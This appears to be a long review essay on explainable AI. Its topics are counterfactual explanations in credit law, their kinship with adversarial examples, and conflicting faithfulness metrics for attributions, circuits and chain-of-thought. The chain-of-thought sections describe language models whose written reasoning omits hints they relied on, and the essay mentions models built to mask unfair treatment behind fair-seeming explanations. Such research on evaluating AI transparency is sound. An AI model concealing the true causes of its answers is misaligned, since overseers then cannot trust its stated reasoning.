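Bordt and colleagues think this kind of freedom makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable for many legal purposes. They distinguish between cooperative and adversarial situations. An engineer debugging a model, or a company helping doctors detect skin cancer, wants the most informative explanation available. A bank that has rejected an applicant may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it. Many machine-learning papers implicitly assume a cooperative situation, while most legal discussion concerns adversarial ones.

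In an adversarial situation, the bank can mislead an applicant with a true explanation. Suppose its formula also subtracts 1 point from everyone in a certain district. An applicant from that district has an income of 4.5 and a debt of 3, and scores 9 − 9 − 1 = −1. The bank could truthfully say that €3,300 less debt would have been enough. It could also truthfully say that someone with the same finances in another district would have got the loan. The applicant would learn of possible discrimination only from the second explanation.

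The 2025 ruling would help here, but perhaps not enough. The court said people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, which would include the district. But it also said the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently clear if it described how different data would have changed the result. If a bank could satisfy the law with one counterfactual of its own choosing, it could leave out the district.

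An outside examiner might not be able to detect such a choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and the one about debt would pass. An examiner who can run the model doesn't need the explanation, because it would be easier to resubmit the application with a different address and see whether the decision changes.

Bordt and colleagues limit their argument to explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data, and to methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. Even within those limits, regulators could reduce the bank's freedom, for example by requiring it to report the effect of changing each item of data separately, which would expose the role of the district. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge a role for regulation but think that no rule can entirely remove the discretion of a company that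 uses a black box. They conclude that if society isn't willing to accept any such discretion, the only solution is to ban black boxes for these decisions and use models that people can understand directly.

Agreeing on a definition of "explanation" wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the bank and the applicant could still want different things from an explanation.

### The same calculation as an attack

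Other machine-learning researchers had been solving the same optimisation problem for years. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a neural network misclassify it, and found changes too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced DeepFool, a faster way to find such changes. For a model with a linear score, DeepFool uses the same formula that gave (0.15, −0.23) for the loan applicant.

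The results look so different mainly because a photograph contains many more numbers than a two-question loan application. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, each pixel has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the score is −1. Changing every pixel by just 0.001 in the right direction raises the score by

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1

This is enough to change the model's answer, but nobody would see the difference. Real credit models fall somewhere in between, since they often use dozens or hundreds of facts about each person, as Bordt and colleagues note.

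Some researchers have described counterfactual explanations as adversarial examples under a different name. The most obvious difference is intent. A counterfactual is meant to help an applicant and an adversarial example is meant to fool a model, but the same software can produce the same numbers for both purposes. They also differ in how plausible the change must be. A counterfactual that requires an applicant to become ten years younger is of little use, while an attacker only needs a change that escapes notice.

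The clearest way to tell an adversarial example from a counterfactual explanation is to check whether the right answer changes. In 2022 the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argued that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual explanation need not be. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a model that now labels it an ostrich is wrong. The loan applicant could reach a score of 0 by paying off €3,300, which might make them a safer borrower, or by moving the debt into a relative's name for a week. The bank would see identical data in both cases, but the second would trick it.

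The formula can't distinguish between these cases because it contains the model's answer but not the right one. Anyone who uses it to give advice also needs to know how the data relate to the world.

### What each field learned late

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognized the connection between counterfactuals and adversarial examples in their original paper, even though the different names could have led to duplicated work. They pointed out that existing methods for producing adversarial examples could also generate counterfactuals.

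Counterfactual researchers were slower to act on the older work, which implied that if a tiny, meaningless change can flip a model's answer, the nearest counterfactual may reveal a quirk of the model rather than a sensible reason for its decision. In 2019 Laugel and colleagues proposed testing for this by checking whether a counterfactual is connected to real examples that the model classified correctly. In 2021 Slack and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals seemed to treat groups fairly until a slight change to the inputs of people in the favoured group gave them a much easier route to approval. Bordt and colleagues worry about this sort of manipulation.

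Ideas also travelled in the other direction. Research on adversarial examples had focused on images, where an attacker can change any pixel. In tables of personal data, some values can't change, and a bank employee may notice an odd one. In 2019 Ballet and colleagues adapted attacks to such data by concentrating the changes on features an expert would consider unimportant. Their team included Laugel, who worked on counterfactuals, and Pascal Frossard, one of DeepFool's inventors. Since some of the same people worked on both topics, the delay in each direction probably had more to do with different data and goals than with unfamiliar words. Similarly, the largest citation gaps around counterfactual explanations were with applied fields such as brain-tumour imaging.

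In 2019 Ustun, Spangher and Liu studied "recourse", a person's ability to get a different decision by changing things within their control. Their method looks for a feasible set of actions that doesn't require changing facts such as age. A counterfactual without this restriction might explain a refusal but give the applicant nothing to act on.

In 2021 Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued that the nearest counterfactual doesn't always show the easiest action, because changing one thing can change another. Suppose the first applicant's debt falls by €1 for every €2 their income rises. The applicant then needs to earn only about €2,900 more, because their debt also falls by about €1,450 and the two changes together raise the score by about 1. If their debt stayed the same, they would need to earn €5,000 more.

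Economists and computer scientists were meanwhile studying similar behaviour from the bank's side. Hardt and colleagues named it "strategic classification" in 2016. In their model, applicants spend money or effort to change their data, and the bank designs its rules with this in mind. An applicant who follows recourse advice could look to the bank like someone gaming the system. In 2020 Miller, Milli and Hardt argued that designing rules that encourage real improvement requires knowledge of cause and effect, much as Karimi and his co-authors did for recourse. The two groups reached this conclusion at about the same time, though they used different terms and approached the problem from opposite sides.

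Recourse researchers borrowed directly from work on adversarial examples to study what happens when a bank updates its model. Suppose the first applicant earns €1,500 more and pays off €2,300, as the bank advised, which brings their score to about 0. If the bank has since raised the weight on debt from 3 to 3.1, they now score about −0.28 and fail again. In 2021 Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju adapted adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst small changes to its inputs. They used it to find advice that would still work after the worst small changes to the model.

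A simple safety margin would also have worked in this example. If the bank had aimed for a score of 0.5 and advised the applicant to earn about €2,300 more and owe €3,500 less, an applicant who followed that advice would have passed under either formula. The 2025 ruling suggests telling people what would have led to a different result, which doesn't guarantee the outcome of their next application. It doesn't require a safety margin.

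## Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Suppose a model takes two inputs and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Both are 1, and someone explains the output by citing the first input. One researcher tests this explanation by setting only the second input to 0. The output stays at 1, so the first input is sufficient and the explanation passes. Another researcher sets only the first input to 0. The output is still 1, so the first input isn't necessary and the explanation fails.

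The results swap if the model outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Keeping only input one then gives 0, and removing it also gives 0, so the explanation fails the first test and passes the second. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same reversal for the two directions of activation patching. Both tests are sound, but they measure different properties, and researchers call both "faithfulness".

Researchers also have to decide what "removing" an input means, since the model needs some number in its place. Suppose input two is 1 in 99% of examples, and a researcher replaces each removed input with its value from another example. An explanation that keeps no inputs would then pass the sufficiency test, because the output would almost always stay at 1.

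### What each community measures

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and researchers mostly agree on this general idea. But nobody can check this directly, because a researcher who already knew the reasoning process wouldn't need the explanation. Each community therefore tests something it can measure instead.

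XAI researchers mostly test feature attribution. In a deletion test, they remove the inputs with the highest scores, often one at a time, and record how fast the output falls. In an insertion test, they start from an empty input and add the highest-scoring parts first. Both tests can mislead, because a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. As a remedy, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which researchers remove the high-scoring inputs from the data, train the model again and measure how much accuracy it loses.

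Because ROAR retrains the model, though, it measures whether the remaining data contains the same information as the removed inputs, which may have little to do with what the original model used. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and the original model used only the first. An explanation that gives the first input all the credit is correct, but it fails ROAR because a new model trained without that input can use the second and lose no accuracy.

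NLP researchers often calculate two scores for the words that an explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without those words

sufficiency = output for the full text − output for those words alone

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. In the opening example, both scores are 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible result for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness.

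Mechanistic researchers test circuits. They replace the activations outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. For the John and Mary task, the score is

faithfulness = circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference

If the full model prefers the right name by 3 and the circuit prefers it by 2.4, the circuit is 80% faithful.

The fourth meaning concerns a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the most common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, its reasoning counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

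The first three communities ask some of the same questions under different names. The XAI names below come from a review of how XAI papers evaluate their methods, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022).

| Question | XAI | NLP | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output change without this part? | Deletion check | Comprehensiveness | Replace the circuit's activations |
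| Does the output survive with only this part? | Preservation check | Sufficiency | Replace everything outside the circuit |

Jacovi and Goldberg found that some authors use "fidelity", "accountability" or "descriptive accuracy" to mean faithfulness or something close to it.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests they reviewed to three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse:

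- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Deletion tests depend on the third assumption. The opening example violates it, because the effect of removing one input depends on whether the other is present.

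The other two assumptions help explain the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace argued that the weights don't, and relied on the second assumption. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised their work and relied more on the first.

The first assumption would cause trouble in mechanistic research. It implies that an explanation method should give the same explanation for any two models that always produce the same outputs. Nauta and colleagues list a similar requirement, "implementation invariance", among the tests XAI researchers use. But two networks could check whether at least one of two binary inputs is 1 in different ways, one by adding the inputs and checking the total, and the other by taking the larger input. A mechanistic researcher would want different explanations for the two networks, so this test can't be used for circuits.

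Retraining doesn't carry over well to circuits either, since a retrained network may have a different circuit. Researchers also can't run a paragraph of written reasoning on its own, as they can a circuit. The nearest equivalent is simulatability, which measures how much better a person or another model can predict the output after reading the explanation.

Other tests have moved between communities. Researchers have applied the randomisation test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. CC-SHAP uses attribution scores to check whether a model's answer and its written explanation depend on the same input words. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a test that uses sparse autoencoders to find concepts active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. The test then removes those concepts while the model answers directly and measures how much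 less likely that answer becomes. This shows whether the shared concepts affect the answer, but not whether the written reasoning mentions them, because a concept can be active in the model without appearing in the text.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagined a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions. An HCI researcher could reasonably call this tool a success, but it would be completely unfaithful because the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

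### When explanation methods disagree

Data scientists often face a related problem, in which two methods explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

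Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 highest-scoring words. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole regions, ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of their measures need a baseline. For one dataset with only seven features, the team compared the top five. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so this measure can't fall below 60%, and random rankings would average 71%.

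On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave results similar to those of integrated gradients. But methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other.

A simple model shows why. Suppose

output = 2a + 0.5b

with a = 1 and b = 10. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so a ranks first. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 5, so b ranks first. Both rankings are correct. The first shows which input would change the output more if it rose by 1, and the second shows how much each input adds compared with an input of zero. This model hides nothing, so no improvement in the tools would make the rankings agree.

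Some disagreement probably comes from error. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so the methods may make different errors.

In a second study, the team showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. The paper's best-known figure is that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements at work or didn't know how to. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had a personal rule, five had no method, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

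*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare users from having to choose between explanations, but agreement doesn't show that either one is right. In the example above, the two rankings would match only if training changed the model's weights.

### Circuit scores that depend on the method

Mechanistic researchers have a similar problem when they test whether circuits are faithful. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that researchers make in these tests. For example, they can replace whole components or only the connections between them, and the replacement can be zeros, an average or an activation from another sentence. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same choices.

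They then retested the circuit for the John and Mary task, which Wang and colleagues had published with a score of 87%. The score rose when they replaced connections instead of components, and fell when they made the replacements at every position in the sentence rather than only where the circuit called for them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described gave a median well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

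Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points in one sentence and 0.5 in another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging these gaps first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave them the lower score. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while matching the model poorly on many sentences.

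Miller and colleagues next studied networks whose correct circuits should be known, because a program called Tracr builds them directly from written instructions. One of these networks computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros destroys the position, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. But replacing it with the activation from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text, so by this test the connection doesn't belong.

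Conmy and colleagues had taken the first answer as correct and used it to judge three automatic methods that search for circuits by the second kind of replacement, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the second answer as the standard, all three found the circuit perfectly. The apparent mistakes came from comparing answers to two different questions, even though the researchers were in the same community and used the same terms.

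A circuit can also score well even if it leaves out part of the mechanism. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, a circuit containing only one can be 100% faithful. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that researchers have to patch in both directions to be sure of finding every component.

### Does written reasoning reveal its causes?

The hint test for written reasoning requires someone to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared three ways of deciding, using 10,276 cases in which one of 12 language models had switched to the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The first method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to judge the cases where the search found nothing. The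 third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

The first method rated 74.4% of the cases as faithful, the panel method 82.6% and Claude 69.7%. The panel method and Claude differed most on "sycophancy" hints, which appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people. The panel method rated 97.3% of these cases as faithful and Claude only 53.9%. Across all hints, the panel method accepted 883 of the 885 cases on which the two disagreed. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgement.

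Young's figures for the phrase search are inconsistent, unlike those for the other two methods. The breakdown by model gives about 74% overall, but the breakdown by type of hint gives about 82%. Young doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct, and attributes the differences between their results to what each one measures. The phrase search checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning relied on it.

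Chen and colleagues had reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's last two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%. The studies also differed in their prompts and model versions. Because both used the word "faithfulness" for their scores, a reader who compared only the scores might think the model had become much more open about its reasons. Calling one score a mention rate and the other a reliance rate would make this mistake less likely.

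Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. In their experiments on three small language models, the test rated at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and it passed if the answer changed. In many settings more than 20% of the failures passed, and in one setting 60% did. In the second, they made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. For one of the models, at least half of the failures they could test this way passed.

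All of these results can be correct. Suppose a model sees the professor's hint, writes a bad argument for B without mentioning the professor, and then answers B because of that argument. Replacing the argument with dots changes the answer, so the reasoning passes that test. It fails the hint test because it doesn't mention the hint that led to the argument. Someone watching for hidden motives would care more about the hint test. The unlearning test is also lenient, since reasoning passes if a single step affects the answer.

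Zaman and Srivastava also generated many samples of reasoning for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. For one model and type of hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 samples. They take such increases as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete. But if each sample had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 samples would be

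1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

even though 90% of the individual samples left it out. A user normally sees only one.

Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had brought to language models. The analysis showed that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry part of the hint's effect on the answer. So omitting the hint doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant to the answer, though it does leave the reader unaware of the hint's influence.

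Training a model to do better on one test of faithfulness may not help with the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines two kinds of faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness is about whether the written reasoning affects the answer, and parametric faithfulness is about whether that reasoning matches what the model has stored in its weights. The paper describes the two as related but "asymmetric".

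### Testing the tests

If researchers know which of two explanations is more faithful, they can check whether a test scores it higher. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced this idea for feature attribution in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), using random scores as the unfaithful explanation. They called the share of pairs a test ranks correctly the test's diagnosticity.

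Random words don't make a believable written explanation, so for their benchmark, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava instead changed what a model treats as true. If one copy of a model treats Rihanna as a researcher and another treats her as a lawyer, both will answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that fits the copy being questioned.

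One study tested seven measures of faithfulness on two models and four tasks, and none beat the chance level of 0.5 in every case. The most reliable measure, which rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Results also varied between models. On the fact-checking task, the measure that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 for one model and 0.28 for the other.

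The benchmark penalizes tests that only give a pass or fail, because when both explanations pass, it counts the tie as a mistake. On the same fact-checking task, the pass-or-fail version of the dots test scored 0.008, while a version that measured how far the probability of the answer moved scored 0.82. The planted beliefs were also unreliable on one of the four tasks, so the supposedly correct explanation may have been wrong there.

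*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares tests of faithfulness with labels for individual pieces of reasoning. On one set of logic questions, tests that altered the reasoning or the answer options agreed poorly with the labels, with kappas from −0.15 to 0.30 across four models (0 is chance agreement).

Other benchmarks compare the explanation methods themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) used four tasks and five language models to test methods from several research communities. Attribution patching and similar methods were among the best at finding circuits. The best method for finding where a model stores a particular variable was one that researchers train with examples of that variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

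The BlackboxNLP workshop used this benchmark for a competition, so NLP and mechanistic researchers could compare their methods on the same scale. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the organisers scored each method on circuits of many sizes and combined the results, which prevents a team from winning by picking a convenient size. Fixing the procedure makes scores comparable, but it can't show that the procedure is right for another purpose. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that a different procedure could change the ranking.

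### Would common terms help?

Most of the disagreements would remain even if researchers shared a vocabulary. The gradient methods, the circuit scores and the dots test give different results because they measure different things, and researchers within a single community obtained most of the conflicting results.

Better terms would still prevent some mistakes. "Completeness", for example, can mean that attribution scores add up to the total change in the output, that a circuit includes every relevant component, or that an explanation covers enough for its intended use. Nauta and colleagues classify the deletion check in the table above under completeness, but they classify a version that deletes features one by one mainly under "correctness". Someone comparing two reviews by their headings could easily think researchers had tested different properties.

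Many XAI researchers hardly tested their explanations. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method. A third offered only examples that looked convincing, 58% used some numerical measure, and 22% ran a study with users. Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often "coherence", or agreement with what people already believe. Measuring coherence can penalise faithful explanations. If a model recognises dogs by the grass behind them, an accurate heat map will highlight the grass and score badly.

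Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review a sample of more recent conference papers, and it classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness. Of the 34 practitioners they surveyed, 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used numerical measures, and eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it.

### Two proposals for standards

Moshkovitz and colleagues want precise definitions and less effort spent on new methods. Their checklist for papers consists of a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that suits the goal, a real application, and an evaluation with the intended users. They aim this mainly at methods meant to help users, and exempt research that seeks only a scientific understanding of neural networks.

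They also respond to the objection that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their models becoming more accurate, whereas explanation researchers have no such signal of progress. They accept another objection, that imperfect methods can help people now, but think neglecting the foundations will waste more effort in the long run.

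Srinivas (2026), one of the paper's authors, hopes the field will eventually find an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that computer-vision researchers accepted as a measure of progress. A single contest would be difficult for faithfulness, because the method that scores best on sufficiency may score poorly on necessity. A set of contests, each for a stated purpose, seems more realistic.

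*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes standards for mechanistic research. It starts from two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods ruled out a direct comparison. The paper calls for a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work, much of which is now lost in chat servers and social media. The most useful advice would become guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it.

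They partly follow the example of biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information to report about experiments that measure gene activity. Their sample guidelines include some from other communities, such as the randomisation test from saliency research and a warning from NLP that probes find only correlations.

Lan and colleagues worry that a checklist could give a "false sense of rigor", so they want the guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision. Their examples so far, such as testing a method on random models and trying several sets of prompts, are quite general. A researcher could follow them all and still repeat the mismatch in the Tracr experiment, because none requires the circuit and the standard for judging it to use the same kind of replacement.

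## How often explanations are tested on people

Most papers that propose explanation methods don't test them on people. Only an experiment with people can show whether they understand an explanation, since one that matches a model's computation perfectly can still confuse its reader. Estimates of how many papers include such experiments vary greatly, partly because researchers use different terms for them.

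### Counting human studies

The lowest estimate of the share of XAI papers that test explanations on people is 0.7%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). Working with a librarian, the team searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 on XAI. Of these, 253 also used terms suggesting human evaluation. They read those, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested an explanation on people.

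Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, but this assumes none of the unread papers contained a human study. The second search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It didn't look for "study" or "participant", so an abstract describing "a user study with 100 participants" would not have matched.

The second search seems to have missed at least one large experiment. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on 1,626 people. Its abstract contains "explainable AI" and "user studies" but none of the phrases in the second search, so under the published search terms it would count as an XAI paper without a human study.

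Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine in ten human studies, the true share would be only 7%. Reviewers who read every paper in a smaller set found much higher shares:

| Source | Papers | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 XAI papers, of which they read 253 | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing an explanation method | 22% |
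| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI* | 14 research articles from a workshop's reading list | 29% |

These groups of papers aren't equivalent, because the 18,254 probably include many that only apply an existing method, where a user test is less necessary. But the search clearly missed many user studies. Rong and colleagues, whose search terms included "user study" and "participant", found 97 papers with human tests at nine conferences over five years. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) searched eight databases for *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* and gathered 100 user studies. It is hard to believe that all of Scopus contained only 128 in a decade, so the 0.7% is best treated as a minimum.

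Suh and colleagues' findings about the papers they did read are more reliable. Of the 237 on-topic papers with terms suggesting human evaluation, 46% didn't test their explanations on people. Some only compared their results with labels supplied by people, and others described their method as explainable by design. Of the 128 papers with a human study, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

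### What the social sciences offered

Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for their users. They checked this against the reading list of that year's main workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 articles they judged on topic, four cited relevant research on how people explain things, and one more built on such research. Three of the 17 had no method to test, and four of the other 14 used data from human experiments, including the paper that introduced LIME and the 2004 paper on the US Army training game. Suh and colleagues therefore wrongly state that none of the articles included empirical testing.

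A main finding that Miller and colleagues wanted engineers to use is that "why" questions usually contain a hidden comparison. Someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, in which case "because he was hot" is a poor answer. When the comparison is known, a program can give a shorter answer because it needs to explain only the difference between the two cases. People also prefer simple explanations, sometimes even to more probable ones.

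Only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues read cited this criticism, and six of those had a human study, about the same proportion as among the other papers. This count is an incomplete measure of the criticism's influence because it leaves out citations of Miller's much longer review of the same research.

### What happened when people saw explanations

In the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations usually made people feel that they understood a model better. Tests of actual understanding, such as asking people to predict the model's output, gave much less consistent results. In one study, people became less confident in their understanding once they had to apply it.

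About half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with random ones, found that explanations increased trust. In one study, they increased trust in a simulated self-driving car but not when people watched footage of real driving. In another, explanations made novices perform better and experts perform worse. Rong and colleagues also warn against comparing explanation methods only with each other, because one will always score best even if none of them helps.

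Three sets of experiments produced results that should have interested anyone building these methods. In the first, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). In the main comparison, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the presentation.

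People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's price estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The estimate was far too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than people who saw only the prediction, even though the weight gave them the information they needed to spot the problem. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

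Information overload seems to have caused the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. In a third experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw its weights were better at correcting its mistakes than people in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage almost disappeared. Both remedies are easy to apply, and neither requires a new explanation method.

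These participants were members of the public. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, the people many explanation tools are made for. They gave 11 of them a model trained on deliberately flawed data and one of two popular tools, SHAP or InterpretML. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four participants noticed the jump. Only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under several names.

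Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. At most 6% of participants could accurately explain what the scores on any type of chart meant, and around half didn't understand them at all. One of the 11 participants in the earlier study had reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

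Bansal and colleagues examined whether explanations help people decide when to take an AI system's advice. Earlier studies had reported benefits, but mostly with systems much more accurate than the people using them. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with help from an AI system, which was 87% accurate by itself. When the system is that much more accurate, even a meaningless explanation will improve people's results if it leads them to accept more advice.

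They therefore chose questions that people and the AI system answered about equally accurately. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the system also highlighted the words behind its answer, they were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference.

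The similar totals combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether or not it was right, which improved their accuracy when the advice was right and often reduced it when the advice was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the system's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Perhaps the system's mistakes on those reviews were so obvious that people learned to rely on it less.

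Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their decisions didn't improve significantly. Replacing the automatic highlights with ones chosen by a member of the research team made no significant difference either.

### Whether later tools changed

If researchers neglected these experiments, unfamiliar vocabulary is a poor explanation. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, co-wrote the paper by Bansal and colleagues, and several of InterpretML's developers co-wrote the 2020 paper by Kaur and colleagues. Kaur and colleagues chose the word "interpretability" because machine-learning researchers used it more. That choice probably kept their paper out of the 18,254, because the search matched "interpretability" only when it appeared right beside a term such as "AI" or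 "machine learning".

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretability Gone Bad* that some of the research on human explanation led toolmakers to add interactive features and answers to "what if" questions. The team tested such features on 119 machine-learning practitioners, giving some no explanation tool, some fixed charts, and others an interactive dashboard from Google or Microsoft.

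People with fixed charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive dashboards didn't solve the problem and took more effort to use. Kaur and colleagues think people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and a chart provides one quickly. Interactivity mostly had positive effects in the studies Rong and colleagues reviewed, so the result may depend on the task or on how the dashboard works.

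It is harder to tell whether the experiments influenced the explanation methods themselves. Rong and colleagues also examined later papers that cited user studies, and found that the studies were influential in applications such as medical diagnosis, recommendation systems and robotics. But they were looking for applications, so their findings don't show how often the inventors of new explanation methods used the studies' results.

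Some of the separation is a sensible division of labour, since a researcher who develops a faster way to calculate attribution scores may have little use for advice about warning labels. But the finding about bad advice is relevant to almost any method that supports decisions. Researchers could easily act on it by comparing each new explanation with showing only the system's confidence. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues were still urging machine-learning researchers to test explanations on their intended users.

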